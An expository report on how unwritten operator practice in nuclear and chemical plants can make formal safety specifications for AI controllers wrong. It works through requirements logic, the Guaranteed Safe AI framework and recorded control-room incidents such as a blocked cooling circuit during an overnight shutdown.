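# Written procedures, operator practice and flawed formal safety specifications

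## Procedures, practice and formal safety specifications

A written procedure, also called a standard operating procedure (SOP), tells the operators of a plant which steps to take and under what conditions. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids all depend on such procedures. Operators also do much that no procedure records. They interpret steps according to what the plant is doing, act on sounds or trends they have never described to anyone, and use workarounds, which are actions outside the procedure that get the job done despite a fault or a gap. These unrecorded practices create a new kind of problem when engineers want to hand control to an AI system and prove mathematically that the system is safe. The proof requires a precise statement of what "safe" means, and the obvious sources for one are the manuals and interviews with willing operators.

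### The control room and its documents

*Conduct of Operations*, a set of US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training slides on one type of American reactor, lists a minimum crew of seven for a single unit at power. A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant, and a unit supervisor gives the orders. One licensed operator stays at the reactor controls and watches them continuously while another runs tests and keeps the log. A technical advisor must be within ten minutes of the control room, and two unlicensed operators work outside it.

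Much of the fast safety response is automatic. In a nuclear plant, protection systems shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling when a measured value crosses a set point. Chemical plants have interlocks, which automatically block an action or stop equipment on the same principle. The NRC defines emergency operating procedures (EOPs) as covering what the crew must do after a disturbance has pushed the plant past those set points.

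Even the routine for alarms leaves some judgment to the operator. When an unexpected alarm sounds, the operator silences it, tells the supervisor, takes any immediate action, checks for other alarms that arrived with it, acknowledges it and turns to the procedure for that alarm. In an emergency, operators stop following this routine and announce only the alarms that are significant for the emergency procedure in use, and they have to judge which those are.

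According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power* (1998), a nuclear plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 changes a month, enough work for 12 to 21 full-time staff. Engineers typically write many of the procedures, often at the reading level of other engineers, although some users have only a secondary education. Some plants narrow the gap between writers and users by rotating technical staff through the writing group for a year or two.

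The IAEA considers it neither appropriate nor possible to write a procedure for every activity. It lists tasks that generally need none, such as operating a valve manifold with only a few valves or rebuilding a valve that has no safety role. Training and supervision cover those. The IAEA also suggests keeping assumptions in separate documents, because including them makes a procedure harder to use. Someone who reads only the procedure may therefore not learn the reasons and assumptions behind it.

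American chemical plants are legally required to keep their written procedures consistent with how operators work. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA, requires employers to write procedures for each phase of operation, from first start-up to emergency shutdown. Employers must review the procedures as often as necessary to make sure they reflect "current operating practice", and certify every year that they are current and accurate. But the manager who signs the certification may not know about every practice in use, such as those on night shifts the manager has never worked.

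### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

The chemical rule tries to keep what safety researchers call work-as-imagined consistent with what they call work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done. Work-as-done is how somebody actually does it, on one occasion or routinely.

The distinction predates the terms. The neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge had found that the aptitude tests of the time did not correspond to real jobs, and in 1955 they published *L'analyse du travail*. In his introduction, excerpted in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work, Ombredane says the analyst should study both what workers do and how they do it, distinguishing the requirements of the task from the worker's conduct. The ergonomist François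 Daniellou notes that the field long contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work". French-speaking ergonomists also call these task and activity.

Researchers elsewhere developed similar ideas. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished between using practised skill, following stored rules, and reasoning from knowledge of the system. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that plans are a resource people draw on while they act, and do not determine what they do.

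Hollnagel attributes the gap mainly to the distance between planning work and doing it. People who plan their own day soon notice when the plan fails, and adjust the plan or the work. Procedure writers plan for others, at a different time and place, with incomplete and partly obsolete information, and have few chances to learn how the work went. They also have to imagine the conditions in which it will happen. In highly regular industries such as chip production, it can be worthwhile to make the real conditions match the imagined ones. Hollnagel thinks this is unattainable in most other industries, and concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle. His argument, made in a short magazine article, rests on long experience rather than measurement. It also leaves open whether operators should follow the rules anyway, which safety researchers still dispute.

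Hollnagel does not want managers to force practice to match written procedures. He also does not want them simply to rewrite the procedures to match practice, because working conditions keep changing and practice changes with them. An engineer who copied today's practice into a specification would have the same problem next year.

### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

Knowledge may be missing from a manual because nobody bothered to write it down, because people would rather not disclose it, or because they cannot put it into words. In the first case, a simple question may recover it. The second case calls for trust, and the third for some method other than asking.

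A lot of unwritten knowledge could be stated but has not been. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001), who studied how physicists pass on experimental skill, describes two ways in which knowledge stays unsaid though nobody is hiding it. In "mismatched salience", the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. In "unrecognized knowledge", the expert does something in a particular way without realising that it matters. Both can happen when an engineer interviews an operator.

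Collins's case concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, while no one in the West could get above about 50 million. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The team then tried 20 ways of suspending one Russian crystal, and these failed too. They first measured a value above 100 million in June 1999, after the Russian physicist had returned to work beside them for another week. The case is an imperfect test of the idea, because he had by then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the earlier crystal was poor, and Collins attributes only some of the long delay to unwritten skill. Still, explanation alone had not been enough, even between experts who were willing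 to share what they knew.

In the second case, operators are unwilling to say what they do. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works on human factors, adds the terms work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed to the vocabulary. In *Mind the Gap*, Shorrock (2021) calls work "taboo" when people do it but do not disclose it. Such work is usually missing from both the rules and other people's picture of the job. An operator who skips a slow check on busy nights may still describe it perfectly to a stranger who asks. The interview will then match the manual and seem to confirm that operators follow it.

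Discussions of knowledge that people cannot express usually start with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) begins from the remark that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how cyclists keep their balance. People pick a familiar face out of a crowd but give a description that would fit millions of others. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at volunteers and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The volunteers came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables these were.

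That result should worry anyone who plans to write a specification from interviews, because a sincere expert may give a definite answer that is false. However, the effect was found in a laboratory using meaningless syllables, under conditions unlike those in a pump room. An observer who studies a swimmer's movements can also identify some of what the swimmer does but cannot describe, and Polanyi does not claim that such knowledge is beyond discovery.

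Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Henry, a physician, explains with medical examples in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins's 2010 book. Relational knowledge is unstated only because of how people happen to deal with one another or direct their attention. Somatic knowledge is unstated because of the limits of human bodies and senses, and a suitable instrument might capture it. Collective knowledge rests on social judgement that depends on context, and Collins holds that nobody can ever make it wholly explicit. A doctor using a flowchart to diagnose a rash, for instance, must already be able to tell a rash from a bruise. Similarly, anyone following a step that begins "if vibration is abnormal" must already know what is normal on that machine.

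A machine-learning system might well learn that judgement from examples, but this would not state it as a rule, as a specification requires. Henry's own research is somewhat encouraging. Doctors and patients watched recordings of their consultations and commented on them, and most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, meaning things they had not noticed at the time.

### What a formal safety specification is

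A formal safety specification states in mathematical logic which behaviours of a system count as safe, precisely enough for a computer to check. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few symbols for time. An invented rule for a pressure vessel might look like this:

**G** ( pressure > 80 bar → **F**≤10 s relief valve open )

**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and **F**≤10 s means "at some point within the next ten seconds". The rule is that whenever the pressure is above 80 bar, the relief valve must be open at some point in the next ten seconds. To apply it, a computer treats each possible history of the plant as a sequence of states, each with a pressure and a valve position. A history breaks the rule if the pressure rises above 80 bar and the valve then stays shut for ten seconds. The controller meets the specification if none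 of the histories it could produce breaks the rule. Probabilistic versions of the logic relax this slightly and require, for example, that the rule hold with a probability of at least 0.9999.

Verification shows that a controller meets such a rule. Validation checks that the specification is right for the real setting, including whether 80 bar is the right limit for this vessel and whether ten seconds is soon enough. Procedure writers use the two words in much the same way. The IAEA defines verifying a procedure as determining that it is administratively and technically correct, and validating it as evaluating whether people can use it and whether it will work as intended. A mathematical proof is a very strong form of verification, but it does not validate the specification, because the proof would still hold if the vessel burst at 70 bar.

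### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety case for advanced AI on proofs of this sort, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including the uncertainties. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If no full proof is available, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

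The authors rank possible specifications by how much safety each would give if it succeeded, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as the relief valve rule, are at level 3. Writing such rules is already routine in the design of automatic controllers, so an industrial plant is one of the more favourable settings for the approach.

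In this framework, a proof holds only relative to the world model, which supplies the premises about the plant, and the specification fixes the conclusion. If the model contains a valve that always opens on command and the real valve sticks, the theorem remains true but the vessel is still in danger. If the specification leaves out a hazard, the verifier does not check for it. Engineers use the term "environment assumption" for a claim about the plant, or about the people around the controller, that the proof takes as given.

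Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99 per cent if ε is one in a hundred thousand, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is useful if someone can estimate ε, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a practice they have never heard of. It also doesn't cover errors in the specification.

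Operators are part of the environment too. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing things each person might do and having the verifier check the specification against each one. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but the list must be long enough, because the proof does not cover workarounds missing from it.

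Proponents of world models answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer for assumptions somebody has noticed. It helps less with unwritten practice, which a reviewer cannot find in the model and question because nobody has stated it.

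Control engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that accidents often occur when the controller's model of a process does not match the process, whether the controller is a person or a machine. An experienced operator may know corrections to the official model that no document records. Engineers therefore need to know whether specifications drawn from manuals and interviews omit safety-critical knowledge that operators have. If they do, engineers also need to know which elicitation methods (ways of getting knowledge from people, documents, observation or data) will recover it.

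## How a missing practice can make a proved specification wrong

Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system must do before anyone builds it. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out what a proof about a controller depends on. Their account lets readers work out where an unwritten practice can do damage and which kinds of checking could reveal it.

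### What the proof takes as given

Zave and Jackson separate three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge, here written W for "world", describes what is true of the world whatever the controller does. These are the environment assumptions of the previous section. A specification, S, describes what the controller does at its boundary with the world. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the 1997 paper, explains the difference by grammatical mood: W is in the indicative, which states facts, while R and S are in the optative, which expresses wishes. The three must stand in this relation:

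W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the one on its right.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controller cannot sense entries or make anyone pay, but it can sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. W connects these events to the requirement: visitors cannot enter without first pushing, nobody can push a locked barrier, and a hydraulic damper guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. S can therefore give the controller up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last coin.

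If the damper leaked and the gap shrank to half a second, two visitors could get in on one coin, even though the controller had done everything in S and the proof contained no mistake. Jackson and Zave note that observation could falsify statements of this kind, for example if somebody saw two pushes in a row with no entry between them.

They have no information on how the turnstile behaves if it receives two lock signals in a row, and it might even break, so they write S so that the controller never sends two in a row. An engineer can avoid relying on an unknown in this way only after noticing it, and engineers usually haven't noticed unwritten practices.

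Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider the work complete. The customer must have accepted R as expressing everything they want from the project. Somebody must have checked that W is true of the environment. S must constrain only what the controller can act on, and must not refer to the future. One proof must show that R follows from W and S, and another that W and S are consistent.

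The first two conditions need validation, which Zave and Jackson describe as an informal check. Zave has since written that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 papers, found recurring difficulties in acquiring knowledge of the environment, formalising it and keeping it up to date.

Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that mistakes in W can be fatal. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing in the rain at Warsaw, possibly because its braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This is false when the tyres skim over a film of water. Van Lamsweerde's main illustration is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses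 the accelerator. But air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't intend to move. An engineer could derive either controller's specification without making a logical error.

### A blocked cooling circuit

An ordinary step in a nuclear shutdown can go wrong in the same way. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, recorded control room crews at work, including one shutting down a reactor overnight. Late in the shutdown, the pumps that circulate water through the reactor had become the main source of heat, and the written procedure called for the operator to switch off two of the four. As soon as the operator did so, the pressure in the primary circuit, which contains that water, rose from 33 to 36 bar. An interlock set at 34 bar then blocked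 one of the three circuits removing heat. The operators did not know why the pressure had risen.

It was the end of a shift, so members of two crews discussed what to do. They could open a circuit breaker and physically bypass the interlock, or they could use the spray system to bring the pressure back within the limit. An operator on the arriving crew had met the problem before and knew "a trick" for lowering the pressure by hand. The arriving supervisor had doubts at first but agreed. The spray lowered the pressure by about 2 bar, the blocked circuit came back into operation, and the reactor reached its cold state about an hour later. (Two bar off 36 only just reaches the set point, so the published figures are presumably rounded.)

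Carvalho and colleagues give no formulas, so the simplified formalisation below is this report's own. It covers little besides the pumps, the pressure and the cooling circuits. Suppose an engineer writes a specification for this step from a procedure that contains no warning about pressure, and assumes that the pressure will not change. Time starts just before the step, **X** means "at the next moment", ↔ means "exactly when", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

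| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | **G** ( pressure ≤ 33 ) | The pressure never exceeds 33 bar. |
| W2 | **G** ( circuits = 3 ↔ pressure ≤ 34 ) | All three heat-removal circuits run exactly when the pressure is at or below 34 bar. |
| S1 | **X G** ( pumps = 2 ) | The controller switches off two pumps at once and leaves them off. |
| S2 | **G** ( ¬spray ∧ ¬breaker open ) | The controller takes no action outside the written step. |
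| R | **X G** ( pumps = 2 ∧ circuits = 3 ) | From the next moment on, two pumps run and all three circuits remove heat. |

The proof is short:

1. At every moment the pressure is at most 33 bar (W1), so it is also at most 34.
2. All three circuits therefore run at every moment (W2).
3. From the next moment on, exactly two pumps run (S1).
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give R.

The statements in W and S are also consistent, because a plant that stayed at 33 bar would satisfy all of them. The proof does not use S2, which is included because this controller may do only what the procedure lists.

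Now put in the pressure that the crew saw:

| Moment | Pumps running | Pressure | Circuits running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4 | 33 bar | 3 |
| After the step | 2 | 36 bar | 2 |
| Later, with the controller | 2 | 36 bar, unless it falls by itself | 2, as long as the pressure is above 34 bar |
| Later, with the crew | 2 | about 34 bar | 3 |

At 36 bar, W1 is false. W2 still holds and now implies that the three circuits are not all running. S1 and S2 also hold, because the controller has switched off two pumps and changed nothing else. R is false, but the theorem "if W and S, then R" remains true because it covers only plants in which W holds.

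The controller then does nothing more, because it has completed its step and S2 rules out both remedies that the crew discussed. The circuit stays blocked until the pressure falls by itself or a person intervenes. This would not necessarily be dangerous, since two circuits were still running and Carvalho and colleagues do not report that the reactor was at risk. But the controller would fail its requirement while meeting its specification, so an auditor who compared its actions with S would find nothing wrong. An operator who had seen the pressure rise before had the information that could have corrected W1.

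### How a valid proof leaves room for error

If something goes wrong despite a valid proof and a fault-free controller built to match S, there are only a few possible explanations. Part of W may be false. R may be incomplete, so that the controller satisfies it in a way nobody wanted. Or W and S may contradict each other, in which case no controller could obey S in the real plant and the proof was worthless.

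That list does not include the omission of a needed action from S, because a sound proof fails on such an omission if W is true and R is complete. The proof can succeed despite the omission only if W is false in a way that makes the action seem unnecessary, or if R does not include the result that the action brings about. The omission still needs separate treatment, because correcting W shows that an action is needed but not what the action is.

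Unwritten practice can therefore cause four kinds of flaw: a false environment assumption, a missing action, a missing prohibition, and conflicting rules. Engineers have three broad ways to look for them: verifying the specification by proof, running the controller in a simulation, or going to the plant, its records and the people who work there.

### False environment assumptions

Because a proof takes W as given, verification cannot expose a false assumption unless it contradicts another that somebody has also written down.

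A simulation may expose the error if its model of the plant comes from an independent source. If the engineer who wrote W1 also programmed the simulator, the simulated pressure will stay at 33 bar. A simulator based on detailed physics might show the rise, but Carvalho and colleagues ask whether the pressure transmitters were accurate. If the rise was partly an instrument error, a simulator with perfect instruments would not reproduce it. The plant's records of earlier shutdowns would be a better place to look.

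Expert reviewers may also check what a model contains without noticing what is missing altogether, as Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023) observe in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*. They also describe programs that check a condition in some places but not in others. Where the check is missing, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer thought the condition was always true, thought it irrelevant, or forgot it. A reviewer who finds a pump step with no pressure check has the same problem.

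Analysts can search more systematically by denying each assumption and asking what could make the denial true. The denial of W1 is **F** ( pressure > 33 ), which means that at some point the pressure exceeds 33 bar. Van Lamsweerde uses this method to find the air-conditioning problem in the handbrake example. Analysts work backwards from the denial to particular causes, and experts then judge how likely and how serious each cause is. A formal version of the method has a criterion for when the list of causes is complete, but van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003) acknowledge in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* that the list is complete only with respect to the known properties of the domain. An analyst who had never heard of the pressure rise might write down the denial of W1 and find no cause for it. Still, asking an operator "When might the pressure go above 33 bar here?" is much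 better than asking "Do you follow the procedure?"

Assumptions about people need the same questioning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a system that injects cooling water into a reactor when the water pressure falls too low. Operators press one button to block the injection during normal start-up and cool-down, and another to restore it afterwards. The safety argument therefore depends on operators pressing the first button only at those times and never forgetting to press the second. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an incoming missile because small timing errors had accumulated. Harel and colleagues suggest that the design may have relied on crews resetting the system often.

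Automation can make such an assumption false, because the assumption may hold only as long as operators make it true. Suppose that crews had used the spray at every shutdown, just before switching off the pumps. The records would then show the pressure staying below 34 bar, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that it always does. A controller that replaced the crews but was not programmed to use the spray would make the assumption false on its first night. Van Lamsweerde recommends describing the world both before and after the new machine is introduced. For a controller that takes over from people, the second description must leave out everything those people did without a written instruction, which is impossible if some of their practices have not been discovered. Even good data from the plant can therefore mislead, unless someone asks what the operators were doing when the instruments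 recorded it.

### Missing actions

Once W is right, verification exposes a missing action quite easily. Suppose the engineer learns about the pressure rise and changes W1 to **G** ( pressure ≤ 36 ). The first line of the proof now fails, because a pressure of at most 36 bar can exceed 34. A model checker, a program that searches the possible histories of a system for one that breaks a rule, would return a counterexample with two pumps off, two circuits running and a pressure of 36 bar. A simulation that included the pressure rise would show the same thing.

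The failed proof does not identify the spray as a remedy, but if the model includes the spray and its effect on pressure, a program that searches for suitable control actions could find it without an operator's help. This is an advantage of formal methods, which can sometimes rediscover a practice from the physics and may find a better one. However, the search covers only the actions in the model. If the model leaves out technicians and the movement of staff, the search will not find practices such as calling an instrument technician or sending somebody to look at a valve.

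An incomplete requirement is more troublesome. The written step is to switch off two pumps. An engineer who took the requirement from that sentence alone would write R as **X G** ( pumps = 2 ), which S1 satisfies immediately. The proof would succeed whether or not W1 was corrected, and the blocked circuit would not count as a failure. A simulation would still show the blocked circuit, but an observer would recognise the problem only if they were watching the circuits and knew that all three mattered.

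### Missing prohibitions

Suppose the engineer tries to make the controller more capable by removing S2 and allowing any available action that restores the third circuit. The controller could then use either of the crew's options. Spraying lowers the pressure until the interlock releases, and opening the breaker defeats the interlock while the pressure stays high. If all three circuits run in the model in either case, both options satisfy R. Jureta points out that any specification that meets Zave and Jackson's conditions counts as a solution, and that the conditions don't rank one solution above another. A controller designed to restore cooling as fast as possible would open the breaker if that took less time.

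To prevent this, an engineer has to write the prohibition down, for instance as **G** ( ¬breaker open ). The crew may not have regarded opening the breaker as forbidden, since one of the departing operators proposed it. Carvalho and colleagues ask whether the interlock was needed at that moment, and they think the plant's supplier, its engineering department or the regulator would have to answer. So the operators may not know whether a prohibition is necessary either.

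A simulator exercise in the same study is a clearer example. One step in an emergency procedure was to reduce the pressure in the primary circuit to 80 bar, with no conditions. The instructor interrupted to tell the crew to look at a graph of pressure against temperature first, because hot water can boil when the pressure drops. The unwritten rule prohibits lowering the pressure until the graph shows that it is safe. A controller built from the written step would lower the pressure without this check.

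Verification cannot expose a missing prohibition, and the proof may even depend on the forbidden action. Simulation can help if the model includes the harm. A good thermal model would show the water boiling. In the breaker example, however, a simulation would probably show the controller successfully restoring cooling, unless it also modelled whatever the interlock protects. Some harms, such as slow wear or danger to a maintenance worker in another room, are unlikely to be in the model.

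Visiting the plant is also less reliable for finding missing prohibitions than for finding missing actions. The records show when operators use the spray, but if they show no one opening a breaker, an analyst cannot tell whether operators must not open it or have never needed to. The analyst can learn of the prohibition only if someone explains why the action is unsafe or if the action damages the plant.

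### Conflicting rules

Earlier in the same night's shutdown, the crew had to deal with two documents that they could not both obey. The task plan scheduled instrument tests to begin just after the reactor trip, the automatic or manual shutdown of the nuclear reaction, at 23:30. The test procedure allowed the tests only once the reactor had reached a cold state, which takes at least six hours. With time counted from the trip, and with a generous reading of "just after" as "within an hour", the documents and the physics come to this:

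- Plan: **F**≤1 h ( tests running )
- Test procedure: **G** ( tests running → reactor cold )
- Physics: **G**<6 h ( ¬reactor cold )

The plan requires the tests to run at some moment in the first hour, and the test procedure requires the reactor to be cold at that moment. The reactor cannot physically be cold in the first hour, so no possible history of the plant satisfies the plan, the procedure and the physics together.

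A solver is a program that searches for a way to make every formula in a set true. Given formal versions of the two documents and the plant's six-hour cooling time, it would find none and report that the set is "unsatisfiable". Many solvers can also list a small group of formulas that conflict. Given only the two documents, the solver would return a history in which the reactor cools within the hour and the tests then begin. The documents conflict only in a plant that cools this slowly, so the engineer has to formalise the cooling time as well.

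Van Lamsweerde and Letier found the same kind of conflict in their cooling-water example. One rule required the injection signal to be on exactly when the water pressure was below a low set point. Another required it to be off during normal start-up and cool-down. The rules conflict only when the pressure falls below the set point during one of those phases. They resolved the conflict by adding an exception to the first rule.

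Contradictory rules can also make a proof meaningless. To prove R from W and S, a tool commonly adds the denial of R and uses a solver to check whether any history satisfies the whole set. If none does, R follows and the tool reports a proof. But if W and S contradict each other, no history satisfies the set, whatever R is. If its premises included the plan, the test procedure and the cooling time, the tool could "prove" that the vessel never exceeds 80 bar, and could also "prove" that it always does. As Jureta notes, in classical logic anything follows from an inconsistent set of statements. This is why Zave and Jackson require a separate proof of consistency.

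Some solvers accept weighted rules and, when they cannot satisfy every rule, break those with the lowest total weight. This always yields an answer, but the choice between the plan and the test procedure then depends on weights that somebody may have assigned without knowing why the reactor had to be cold.

The shift supervisor asked the instrument technician which conditions the tests really needed, got no conclusive answer, and authorised the tests anyway. Alarms began to sound almost at once. The automatic protection used the same signals as the alarms, and it started to block important systems, including heat removal. The reactor operator could not tell whether a stoppage came from the tests or from a real fault. The supervisor stopped the tests at about 2 a.m., allowed another attempt at 4, and stopped them again at 5:15. In an interview afterwards, the supervisor admitted that authorising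 the tests had been wrong and explained that the plant had very little time for the shutdown.

The procedure did not give the reason for the cold state. Carvalho and colleagues suggest it may have been to obtain valid results or to avoid disturbing a plant that still needed cooling. The night's events make the second reason more plausible. They also show that the crew's way of resolving a conflict can be worse than the written rule, so an engineer who based a specification on what this crew did would have included a mistake.

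Of the four kinds of flaw, this is the one verification exposes best, provided that engineers formalise all the relevant documents and physical facts and run the consistency check. A simulation that followed the plan would also reveal the conflict, because the tests would come due while the simulated reactor was still hot. Neither method can determine which rule should take precedence. That requires finding someone who knows why the test procedure requires a cold reactor, and in this case neither the supervisor nor the technician who had come to run the tests could explain it.

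## Field observation in control rooms

The overnight shutdown in the previous section is on record because researchers were in the control room. Carvalho and colleagues note that field studies of working nuclear plants are rare, and published ones rarer still, probably because the plants are complex and raise safety and security concerns. An earlier series of studies, which began in Canada, covered much quieter shifts, when the plants were running normally and operators mostly had to keep watch.

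### Monitoring as problem-solving

In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk on research with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns, Roth disputes the common assumption that monitoring a plant in normal operation is a vigilance task, in which somebody watches a steady display and waits for a rare signal. The team observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants, one with an older, almost entirely analogue control room, where instruments were wired to fixed panels, and one with a newer control room that had slightly more computer technology. They wanted to record established ways of monitoring and uncover undocumented techniques.

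The journal article *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) concludes that monitoring is closer to problem-solving, and that the hard part is picking out the findings that matter from a noisy background and following them up, not spotting a faint abnormal reading against a quiet one. Much of operators' monitoring is "knowledge-driven", meaning that they look at an instrument because of something they know about the plant, not because it has caught their eye. For example, an operator who knows that a technician is testing a pump would expect its readings to fluctuate, and would be more worried if they stayed still.

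A manual can list the response to every alarm, but not which alarms are meaningless at a given moment. A controller that carried out every written response would therefore respond to meaningless alarms too. These alarms also become much more frequent when something breaks. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a textbook chapter on control room work, cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could make 500 warning indicators change in the first minute and more than 800 within two.

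Operators get some of their information from the layout of the control room. Kluge retells Vicente's description of a Canadian control room where four operators, each running one reactor with support staff, work in a single open space. Each can see the others' panels and alarms and so keep track of the whole station. An engineer listing the inputs for an AI controller would probably include the instruments of one reactor and overlook the neighbouring panels.

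### Finishing the design

The operators in the Canadian studies also altered their control rooms to suit the job, which Roth and colleagues called "finishing the design". Operators reduced or removed meaningless changes on the displays, made important information stand out, and created information the designers had not intended to provide. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* adds that they shifted some of their mental work onto the interface so they did not have to keep everything in their heads. The team found such strategies in both control rooms, despite their different equipment.

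Carvalho and colleagues, in their summary of the Canadian work, mention the technique of changing set points and alarm levels. A changed alarm level could serve as a reminder. In an invented example, an operator has to drain a tank until the water is 3 metres deep, which will take an hour. The tank's low-level alarm is set at 2 metres. The operator raises the alarm limit to 3 metres, gets on with something else, and stops draining when the alarm sounds.

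This is a sensible thing to do, but the plant's documents still contain the old limit. An engineer who relied on them would write the environment assumption

**G** ( alarm on ↔ level < 2 m )

and it would be false whenever the water was between 2 and 3 metres deep. A controller that shared the plant with this operator might take the alarm as a sign that the tank was running dry, and start to refill it.

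A controller that replaced the operator would not need the trick, because a computer can track a water level for an hour without a reminder. It would need only the instruction to stop at 3 metres. Engineers should therefore not copy every practice they discover, because some make up for the limits of human memory and attention. In those cases, the controller needs only to produce the result the operator wanted.

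Carvalho and colleagues recorded a crew turning off an alarm buzzer. Alarms kept sounding in the control room during the badly timed instrument tests, and the supervisor proposed silencing the buzzer. The crew did so, although reaching inside the alarm rack broke the rules. Carvalho and colleagues think this clearly helped, because the reactor had already shut down and the noise was a nuisance. It probably did help people concentrate, but it also left the crew with one warning fewer if a real fault occurred.

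### A more computerised control room

Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, extended the research to a newer, computer-based control room. They watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in total. They describe both earlier control rooms as older and mainly analogue, so the difference Roth had drawn between those two was presumably small compared with the difference between them and the newer one.

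The operators in the new room used many of the same monitoring strategies but carried most of them out differently. In an analogue room, every instrument has its own place, and anyone can see it by looking up. In a computer-based room, operators call up what they want to see. Kluge mentions systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overview displays, and says that an operator in many control rooms watches three or four screens. Operators can lose their overview or get lost among the displays, a problem known as the keyhole effect. To monitor a reading, an operator might glance at a dial in the old room but have to give up part of a screen to it in the new one.

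This suggests that the purpose of a practice is likely to outlast the actions that serve it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the purpose belongs in the requirement, R, and the actions belong in the specification, S. A list of only the actions would go out of date at the next refurbishment. It would be even less useful to an AI controller, which reads its data directly and has no screen to arrange. However, the comparison covers only three control rooms, all in nuclear plants.

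### Forty hours with five crews

Carvalho and colleagues chose busier periods than the Canadian team. They observed five crews from one plant for 40 hours, only 24 of them in the real control room. There, one crew was shutting the reactor down (12 hours), another was running tests before start-up (6 hours) and a third was raising the reactor's power (6 hours). The other two crews were training for emergencies in a simulator (16 hours). The plant had started operating in 2000, but most of its instruments and control equipment were about 20 years older because of construction delays.

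The researchers had permission to put four analysts with backgrounds in nuclear energy in the control room, and each analyst followed one licensed operator. Three fixed cameras filmed the room, and each licensed operator carried a small recorder in a pocket. After each session the researchers interviewed the shift supervisor about the main decisions. They asked which cues the operators had used, what they were trying to achieve, whether they had considered alternatives, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one.

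The analysts were looking for "micro-incidents", which they define as events that disrupt normal operation and make the crew diverge from what the organisation prescribes. They list ten and describe six in detail, including the blocked cooling circuit, the instrument tests and the emergency step that lowered the pressure to 80 bar.

In normal operation a foreman reads each instruction aloud, and the reactor operator or the operator of the secondary circuit, which carries steam to the turbine, carries it out. Even this was less orderly than it sounds. In about two hours at the start of the shutdown, the foreman left the lectern nearly 40 times to visit the two operators. Over roughly the same period the reactor operator answered 30 phone calls. About half were from people asking about the state of the plant, and about 40 per cent had nothing to do with running it. (One operator admitted to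 sometimes answering the phone at home with "Control Room".)

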